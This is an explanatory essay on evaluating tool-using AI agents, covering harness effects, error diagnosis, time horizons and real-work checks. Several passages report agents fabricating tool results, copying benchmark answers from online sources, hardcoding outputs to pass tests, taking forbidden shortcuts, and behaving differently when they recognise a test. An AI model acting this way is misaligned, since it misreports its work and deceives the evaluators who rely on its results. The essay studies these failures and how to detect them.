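Elicitation is the work of getting good performance from a model. UK AISI lists techniques such as better prompts, extra tools, an improved harness, and generating several answers and choosing the best. How much elicitation evaluators should do depends on whether they want to know what the model could achieve or what a particular product will do.

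The harness can have a large effect on a model's score. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5% once the harness showed it the schemas for its tools. The lower score mostly measured how the model performs when it has to guess the names of the tools' inputs.

| | Best achievable performance | Performance as deployed |
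|---|---|---|
| Question | What could a determined user get this model to do? | What will this product do for its users? |
| Harness and prompts | The best found for each model | Exactly those in the product |
| Tools | Any that help and that such a user could have | The product's full set |
| Budget | Raise it until the score levels off | The product's own limits |
| Keep the same for every model | Tasks, scorer, maximum budget and effort spent on tuning | Tasks, scorer and the product's rules |
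| Meaning of the score | A lower bound on what the model can do | An estimate for this version of the product |

A test of dangerous capabilities usually needs the first kind of result. METR (2024) recommended giving the model the best available harness and tools, although it described its guidelines as informed guesses. The funder Open Philanthropy went further in 2025 and asked for evaluations that establish "reliable upper bounds" within available budgets. A test can't establish such a bound by itself, because somebody may later find a better prompt. A bound is more believable if several teams have tried different methods and the score has stopped rising, but it is still a judgement.

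A standard harness is suitable for comparing systems under identical conditions, but OpenAI warns that it can understate what a model can do. A comparison of models' best performance is therefore fairer when each model gets the same amount of harness tuning, rather than the same harness. The tuning has to use separate practice tasks. Otherwise the harness gradually adapts to the test, and the score will be higher than the model would get on new tasks.

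To measure performance as deployed, the evaluator should test the product without improving it, keeping limits such as a 20-call cap or the routing of some requests to a weaker model. The evaluator should also record the provider and exact version, because the model's name isn't enough to identify it. Kapoor and colleagues found that providers sometimes replace a model's weights without notice, and that some resellers serve versions with different numerical precision. Rerunning a few tasks at the end can help detect such changes. Models increasingly identify their situation as a possible test, so good behaviour in an evaluation, even of an exact copy of the product, is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

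### Find the first wrong step

Comparing scores from different harnesses can show that something outside the model matters, but identifying it usually requires reading trajectories. The first step is to rule out faults in the setup. On three of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents encountered a crashed browser, an unavailable file or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though these obstacles didn't always cause the failure. Instructions can also conflict. AssistantBench tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the harness told them to write an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then lost points because the scorer treated their explanation as an answer.

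If the setup worked, the reader looks for the first mistake that the agent never corrected, which may not be the first failed call. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run, successful or not, contained a failed call. In the CoreCraft example of the faulty computer, Gemini 3 Flash's lookup was fine, and the model's first mistake was stating a delivery date that no tool had returned.

The first mistake deserves the most attention because later ones often follow from it. Gurram tested this by having a model attempt the same task twice. In one run, the harness secretly changed one input of the first call to a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London, and returned the result for Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made calls and none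 was rejected, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. This second comparison is more open to bias because it selects pairs by what happened after the change.

In 286 pairs, the agent succeeded without the change and failed with it. In 157 of these, it never repeated the call with the right value. The study used old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini, and simple simulated tools, so the exact rates don't apply to current agents. It first appeared in April 2026, and the revised version withdraws an estimate of how errors spread because the scoring method had partly guaranteed the result. The paired design provides much stronger evidence than that estimate did.

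The next step is to classify the mistake. These classes, adapted from Gurram's, cover most failures in the refund task:

| First wrong step | Example | Possible cause outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a result without a call | Announces a refund that never happened | The harness dropped the call |
| Makes an invalid call | Leaves out the payment's identifier | The model never saw the schema |
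| Enters a valid but wrong value | Looks up the payment for the June order | A tool's description is misleading |
| Leaves out a necessary call | Never reads the payment record | The tool was missing, or the run hit a limit |
| Misuses a correct result | Reads $20 but refunds $40 | The harness cut the result short |
| Stops or refuses too soon | Tells the customer that refunds are impossible | A safeguard stepped in |

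Gurram's program assigns its classes in a fixed order, like the labels in ThinkingBox, so a person still has to work out which mistake came first. Whoever does this also needs to see what the tools returned. In the experiment above, three judge models that were given only a description of each task and the final answer detected a rise of 2.5 points, when the true rise was 22.

A diagnosis is easy to get wrong, but the evaluator can check it by restoring the environment to just before the suspected mistake, inserting the correct call and letting the agent continue. Identical runs vary, so the check needs several attempts with the correction and several without it. If the agent usually succeeds only with the correction, the suspected step probably caused the failure.

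### Check that reported calls happened

An agent can describe a tool's result without having run the tool. Gurram found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These rates are lower bounds, because the program used to detect fabrication missed roughly a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

Much of the problem came from the harness. When a model wrote a call and a final answer in the same reply, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model executed no tool. The model still invented the result in these runs, but a better harness would have run the call and given it the real one. With ordinary function calling, one Qwen model made tool calls in 93.5% of runs, up from 61%.

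Fabrication can also make an agent look better than it is. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 94% of its ordinary runs. A scorer that looked for matching words passed 63.4% of them because the answers mentioned the right city or event. A check against the tools' real results passed only 5.6%. The model seemed almost unaffected by the altered inputs because it rarely made a call that the harness could alter.

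A program can catch most of this. It should reject any final answer that comes with an unexecuted call, and flag every amount, date or identifier in the answer that appears in neither the user's messages nor the tool results. It should make an exception for sums and converted units. ToolFailBench plants values within its tasks for the same purpose.

### Look for shortcuts in the successes

An agent may succeed at a task for the wrong reason. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks, and people checked a sample of what it flagged. On AssistantBench, they found eight cases where an agent got the benchmark's answers online, either from the dataset on Hugging Face or from a research paper. On the two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

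The harness can also contain the answers. One of τ-bench's official agents included worked examples for the model to imitate, and some of these were real tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results.

The US standards agency NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GPT-5 had solved three of the 40 tasks in a security benchmark with the help of solutions published online, and that o3 had solved one this way.

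Newer models still take forbidden shortcuts. UK AISI found them in 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's runs on security tests and in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, and the details of training seemed to matter more.

CAISI points out that reading a handful of runs is not enough to find shortcuts. If an agent takes a shortcut in 1% of its runs, a random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none. It is better to search every trajectory for the benchmark's name, distinctive phrases from the task, visits to sites that host datasets, and attempts to open the scoring files. A judge model can then look for less obvious shortcuts, and a person should check whatever it flags.

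When someone confirms that an agent used a shortcut, the evaluator should block it and rerun the task for every model, because the agent might have been able to solve the task without it. If a rerun is too expensive, the run that used the shortcut should count as a failure, and the report should give the score both with and without this correction.

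## Check the scores against human work and real use

Even after all of these corrections, a score can be a poor guide to work outside the benchmark. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. The same model did acceptable work on only 4% of a set of real freelance projects that took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Both figures can be right, because writing software that passes automatic tests is different from delivering work a client would pay for.

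Evaluators can check scores against how long people take to do the same tasks, the quality of the finished work, and the tools people give their agents in practice.

### Measure tasks in human time

A pass rate depends on how hard the tasks happen to be. METR makes its results easier to interpret by timing people on the same tasks. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

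1. Skilled professionals attempt each task with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where reliable times are missing, METR uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for shortcuts.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0, to the agent's success rate at each task length.

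One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls each time the length doubles. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 0.7, the agent should pass 33% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is about one hour.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's professionals also start with no background on the project, so an experienced employee might need much less than eight hours for an eight-hour task. Agents also don't have an even chance of passing every task near their horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third,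 always failed about a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

The time a person needs for a task is an imperfect measure of how hard the tool use is for an agent. A shop employee could probably finish the refund task in ten minutes, but the misleading list price and the second kettle can still cause an agent to fail. METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program.

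### Time horizons in late 2026

Long horizons are hard to estimate. The 95% interval around Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the benchmark was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks, many of them with guessed human times. METR (2026) reported in a March note that the suite contained about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks is labor-intensive, since timing two people on each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

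*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

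These results aren't fully consistent with the older ones. A horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would have reached about 68 hours by November. Uncertainty in the February figure or the change of tasks could explain the difference. Forecasters therefore shouldn't draw a trend line between estimates from different sets of tasks.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

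The doubling time barely changes because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor leaves the ratio between two models' horizons unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grows with difficulty, for example if stronger people attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

METR also tested work that no program can score. It had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at these tasks, but the 27-hour figure doesn't apply to them.

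Evaluators can also use human time to measure how much a model helps a person. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so the better researchers couldn't skew the result by choosing the newer model. The people with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot with a single task, and the task had a clear number to improve, which suits current agents.

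### Compare finished work with a professional's

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent can complete a whole paid project. According to The Decoder, its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and are worth a combined $144,000. They cover fields such as software, design, architecture and data analysis. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and has a clear brief, price and deliverable. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

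| Date | Agent's model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first three results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic published the fourth when it released Fable 5.2. The increase is far too large to be chance, since the 95% interval around the latest figure is roughly 35% to 47%. The July tests paired newer models with stronger harnesses, which may explain some of the increase. The lead over other current models is also large, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21% in Anthropic's comparison.

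The automation rate counts a project that is almost good enough as a failure, so small improvements can look like sudden progress. Suppose a project has 20 steps that must all go right. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 93% of the time completes 23%.

If agents mostly complete the cheaper projects, 41% of the projects could also represent far less than 41% of the pay. The median project is worth $200 but the average is $600, so a few expensive projects account for much of the total. A rejected project doesn't show that the agent used its tools badly. The agent may have opened, edited and saved every file correctly but produced an ugly design.

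A test at Epoch AI gives another reason not to rely on benchmark rankings alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities, though another employer might accept work that Epoch wouldn't.

### Check success on a company's own tasks

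OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks inside the company. OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish them without human help, and groups them by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
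| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended more on the type of task than on its length. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An average across all research tasks would hide this gap and give a misleading forecast to a company that used agents for only one of these jobs.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He converts models' scores on Epoch's capability index into METR horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He also argues that the gap is growing.

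OpenAI's four success rates allow a rough check. Suppose every task in a band has the band's middle length on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 or 5.7 hours. METR's type of curve then gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

This supports Naam's point about the level, since even 2.2 hours is far below METR's 27 hours. His point about growth depends on the success rate he chose. At 80%, the horizon hardly changed, but at 50% it doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's trend. The 80% figures are very uncertain because they come from extending a curve, drawn through only two points, to tasks much shorter than those in either band.

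Some failures may also have little to do with the agents. If a quarter of the internal tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach an 80% success rate. Naam discusses this objection in reply to his critics. Researchers may also assign harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the success rate would understate progress.

### Don't mistake activity for finished work

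OpenAI's report also tracks lines of code changed and experiments run, which are easy to count but can rise much faster than finished output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and records of their AI use. It compared changes in the work of developers who adopted AI tools with changes in the work of similar developers.

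Developers made 40% more commits (saved changes to code) with autocomplete. The increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But releases (versions published for others to use) rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased moderately, but total usage didn't increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. A standard economic formula shows what this implies. Let $A$ be the amount of AI work, $H$ the amount of human work and $Y$ the output, with equal weights for illustration:

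$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent comes from $(0.25 - 1)/0.25 = -3$. If all three quantities start at 1 and $A$ rises to 2.8, a 180% increase, $Y$ rises only to 1.24. Unless people also did more, even unlimited AI work would raise $Y$ only to 1.26.

The developers in this study chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have been about to start a busy project anyway. Matching them with similar developers reduces this problem but can't remove it. The study also dates from May 2026, before the current generation of agents. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat tool calls, commits or closed tickets as finished work.

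### Find out which tools people give their agents

Real use can also show whether a benchmark tests the right kinds of tools. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of UK AISI counted public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped remove documentation and unrelated code, 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools remained.

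The same model sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action, categories similar to those Wang, Cheng and colleagues described. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on the two main registries of Python and JavaScript packages.

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
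|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, though a chart caption in UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* gives the starting point as 24%. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can make payments also rose, from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Agents now help build many of the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

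Public repositories leave out the servers that companies build for their own staff, so a bank's agents could make millions of calls without appearing in the census. The repositories also leave out ordinary function calls, which Anthropic says make up most tool-use traffic, and programs that agents run from a command line.

Stein could match download counts to only 3,854 of the servers, which contain about a quarter of the tools. A download records an installation, not a call, so a server that runs for a year after one installation counts only once. Servers that run remotely may never appear in the counts. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, not which ones they use routinely.

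The 65% figure is therefore not the share of calls that change something. A single server can offer both kinds of tool, and an agent with a browser server might spend nearly all its time reading pages. The starting figure is also uncertain. Stein read the descriptions of all existing servers on 1 October 2025, and some of those servers could have gained action tools after they first appeared.

The overall shift is probably real, because downloads moved strongly towards software that lets agents act, but its exact size is less certain. Software and other IT tools account for 90% of the downloads but about 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, so the download figures overrepresent developers.

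### Where the checks agree with benchmark scores

The time horizon, the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's internal results all support the finding from tool-use benchmarks that agents are improving rapidly. They sometimes also match the benchmarks on which model is better. But models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in how much finished work they produce. Claude Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only 1.8 percentage points on Toolathlon, but succeeded nearly twice as often on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

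Benchmarks differ most in how much they suggest an agent can do. Fable 5 scored 83.3% on MCP-Atlas, 61.7% on Toolathlon and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index. There is no general way to convert one score into another, because the tasks and the standards for success are different. The gap is likely to be largest for work that depends on taste, judgement or knowing an organisation well.

The census can't be used to check these scores, because it doesn't record whether agents succeeded. It does show where a benchmark's coverage is poor. MCP-AgentBench, for example, left out servers that store anything between queries, so it tests few of the tools that account for most downloads. An evaluator who wants to predict how agents will perform in ordinary use should include plenty of tasks that change records, although downloads are only a rough guide to how often agents call each tool.

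An organisation can run a small version of these checks on its own work by taking 30 recently finished jobs, recording how long each took, and having an agent repeat them in a copy of the original environment. The people who normally approve such work would judge both versions without knowing which was the agent's, then note how long the agent's version would take to fix. If 15 of the agent's 30 were acceptable, the 95% interval would run from about 32% to 68%. This result couldn't separate two similar models, but it would show that a benchmark score of 90% doesn't carry over to this work.

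## Judge whether it marks a distinct step in capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, several prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the excitement to o3 having learned to search the web and use other tools as part of its reasoning. So some people have already treated better tool use as a milestone, meaning a defined capability that marks a step in AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor think no such threshold matters by itself.

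Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher at Georgetown University, recommends that anyone who expects a sudden change name the specific milestone that will trigger it and explain why. For tool use, this means explaining what an agent just past the milestone could do that an agent just short of it couldn't.

### The case for a step

Giving a model tools changes what "AI as Normal Technology" calls power, the ability to modify the environment, and not capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. With a payment tool, a model can issue a refund instead of only explaining how to do it, but a developer can give that tool to a weak model in an afternoon.

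Tools also let a model go beyond what it can remember or calculate on its own. Language models are mediocre chess players, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a more competent version of o3 could download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. It could also look up facts it never learned and run calculations it would otherwise get wrong.

The best argument for a step concerns error correction. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake at each step with probability $e$, and later repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing $n$ steps is

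$$\bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With a 2% chance of a mistake at each step, an agent that repairs none of its mistakes completes 100 steps 13% of the time. An agent that repairs 90% of them succeeds 82% of the time, and one that repairs 99% succeeds 98% of the time. The longest chain the agent completes half the time is about 34 steps with no repair, 350 with 90% repair, and 3,500 with 99% repair. Raising the share of mistakes it repairs from 90% to 99% might look like a modest gain on a test of error recovery, but it would let the agent take on jobs ten times as long.

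Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) makes a similar argument about software engineering (SWE). An agent that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can in principle continue indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of task length should be easier than the last. But some real mistakes can't be undone, and one misunderstanding can cause many others, which the formula doesn't account for. Even in the formula, the growth is steep but smooth, with no point at which a new ability appears.

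### The case for a continuum

Every named level of tool use has become routine within a few years. Writing a valid function call was a research problem in 2023. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had nearly perfect scores on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, and evaluators had moved on to longer chains of tool calls in messier environments. The CoreCraft hierarchy puts tool use at the bottom of five levels, but even those levels overlap. If progress consists of handling harder versions of the same tasks, any line between "basic" and "sophisticated" is partly arbitrary.

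Another objection is that the tools may be responsible for the agent's success. An agent that wins at chess by running an engine has shown that it can find and run an engine. In other cases, the tool may contribute nothing. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* describes an agent that had to identify the material of a glove in a photograph. Before answering, it wrote code that reloaded the same image, which gave it no new information. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

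The paper tested two open-source agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, on questions about images, charts and mathematics. It compared each with the same agent told not to write code, and with a model that had never trained on tool calls. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93% were also solved by at least one of these alternatives, as were 96% of those that Thyme solved. When DeepEyesV2 called a tool, 9.3% of the time it correctly answered a question that the tool-free version got wrong, and 9.4% of the time it got a question wrong that the tool-free version had answered correctly.

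These results are a good reason to run a version without tools, but they don't show that tools are generally unimportant. The two alternatives had two chances to solve each problem, which raises the overlap. The agents were also small, and a model could often answer the questions by looking at the image. In the refund task, though, an agent couldn't work out by reasoning alone that the customer paid $20.

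A high score achieved with good tools still partly reflects the model, because better models get more out of the same tools. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) tested agents in eight scientific environments and found that the choice of model affected performance more than the harness or the amount of detail in the tools' documentation did.

### Agents do best on work they can check

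Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that on 1 March 2026 the best public models had a 50% success rate on some software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. The estimate applies only to tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need new ideas. Redwood Research expected agents to manage only hours or days of work at 90% reliability, even at the end of the year.

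The method is fairly simple. The agent writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails and repeats this until the budget runs out. It can usually recover from a bad decision, because a later test will probably expose it. Easy checking also helps during training, since the developer can reward successful attempts automatically.

Redwood separates these two advantages by sorting tasks into three groups:

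1. The agent can cheaply check its own work.
2. The developer can check the work for training or evaluation, but the agent can't easily do so.
3. The work is hard for anyone to check.

The paper suggests that the gap in performance between the first two groups is much larger than the gap between the last two. If so, being able to check work during a run matters more than being able to train on it. Most tasks in tool-use benchmarks belong to the second group. In the refund task, for example, a program can check whether $20 was the right amount, but the agent can't run that program.

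Redwood's researcher also gave agents two software projects that would take people three to 30 years. With one or two hours of written guidance and some reminders, the agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On an AI research task that depended more on good ideas, they made a few days' to slightly more than a week's progress. These are one person's estimates, and Redwood didn't disclose the tasks. But later results also show agents completing very large software projects. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents work for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, and the best model had scored 56% by July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

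In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite an experiment from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage, plus money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded its work.

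The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. In both runs, it abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of its model budget. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, it mostly added caveats to its existing findings. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in a different harness on one of the questions, failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the experiment separates tool use from research judgement unusually clearly, because the agent successfully used its tools but produced bad research.

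Two larger or more measurable tests had similar results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports that nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers to existing scientific work. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who proposed the topics. An integrity check rejected 114 of them, most often because a paper described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Those failures are relevant to tool use, which requires an agent to report faithfully what its tools returned. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

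All this is good evidence that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Showing growth would require repeating the same open-ended tests over time, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan to do. Agents have also improved quickly at some work that no program can score, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But those projects come with a clear brief, while a researcher has to decide what is worth doing. An agent can therefore become very good with tools long before it can choose its own goals well.

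### Do tools hide missing abilities?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It uses ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, each weighted 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

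Hendrycks and colleagues argue that products hide such gaps through "capability contortions", in which a strong ability makes up for a weak one. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text at every step instead. A model that recalls facts unreliably can search for them. They say search hides the fact that the model can't dependably retrieve what it absorbed in training and has no lasting record of its own experience to update. They warn of a "brittle illusion of general capability" that could mislead people about when AGI will arrive. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, agrees that models use these aids "to fake persistence", but objects that under equal weights a model with no long-term memory at all loses only ten points out of 100.

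One reply is that people use tools too, and we don't think less of an accountant for using a spreadsheet. An employer won't care whether an agent remembers a customer or looks her up. Narayanan and Kapoor compare o3 to a shopper who reads reviews, learns which features matter and then revises the list of products. It is fair to include tools in the test if the agent will have them in real use.

Both positions are reasonable because they address different questions. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure a model's cognitive abilities, and they state that their score doesn't directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that their definition also excludes autonomous agency. Nor does the definition specify whether performing when prompted is enough. A perfect AGI score therefore wouldn't show whether a model could run a shop's refund desk.

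The word "brittle" implies a prediction that evaluators can test. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rereading long histories to fail on jobs that accumulate days or weeks of information. There are small signs of this. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, but at one point forgot where certain credentials were. The research agents in Kirgis's experiment gradually stopped following explicit instructions about their schedule and the length of their papers. People forget things too, so a few incidents aren't enough to confirm the prediction.

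An evaluator could run the same job at several lengths, with and without the agent's notes and search tools. If the agent with these aids performs as well on long versions as on short ones, the aids are a working substitute for memory. If its performance collapses on the long versions, the aids masked a gap in memory that didn't show on the short ones.

### Does a tool-use score add information?

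If tool use were a distinct step in capability, tool-use scores should measure something that general benchmarks don't. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found high correlations between them, but these partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks with sparse data over a long period, such as METR's time horizons, look more correlated because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

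*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) estimates the size of this effect from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. A single general factor accounted for 90% of the variation, but only 77% once the steady improvement over time was removed. So even among models of the same age, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, though less consistently than the raw figures suggest. Someone choosing between this month's models will probably learn more from a tool-use score than the raw correlations imply.

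Krakauer also finds that the general factor weakened as reasoning models arrived. When each period is analysed separately, the factor's share falls from 92% to 64%, a drop he links to models "outsourcing" reasoning to tools. This is weak evidence for a separate tool-use ability, because the last period contains only four models, none of the benchmarks tests tool use, and Krakauer defines the period by longer reasoning. The second dimension that Epoch AI found, which favours agentic tasks, is more relevant but only borderline significant.

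None of these studies tests whether a tool-use score helps predict a model's success at real work when its general score is already known, which would be the most useful test. A researcher would take models released within a few months of each other and predict their success first from the general score alone and then from both scores. If the second set of predictions is no more accurate for models left out of the analysis, the tool-use score adds nothing to the general score.

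### What makes a good milestone

Steve Newman, who works at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, proposed four requirements for milestones when GPT-4 was the leading model:

- The milestone is clear, unambiguous and easy to evaluate.
- It relates to something important, such as a crucial capability or an effect on the economy.
- It measures the thing of interest directly. A proxy that works for people may not work for AI.
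- It has no degenerate solutions, which meet the wording but not the intent.

Chess stopped seeming a good proxy for thinking once programs mastered it by search. GPT-4 passed the bar exam without the memory or reliability that a practising lawyer needs. Newman therefore prefers real, economically important tasks, which are harder to complete by methods that work only in artificial settings. He notes that forecasters have often underestimated progress on artificial tasks but overestimated it on self-driving cars.

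Newman's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a program called Racter. It technically achieved the milestone of a published work of fiction by an AI, but it was published mainly because a program wrote it. Similarly, an agent could make its first "unsupervised contribution to open-source software" by correcting a spelling mistake. Any milestone that requires only one success is open to flukes like these, so he likes measures with a scale, such as the percentage of requests that an AI can fulfil.

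Newman acknowledges that real tasks have a drawback. Once AI can do a certain kind of job, people will use it for that job, and the jobs still on offer will be the ones it can't do. The success rate on current jobs could then stay flat while agents improve. Real tasks are also harder to evaluate, so his preference for them partly conflicts with his first requirement.

### Three wordings for tool use

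| | Wording | Easy to evaluate? | Economic weight | Degenerate solution |
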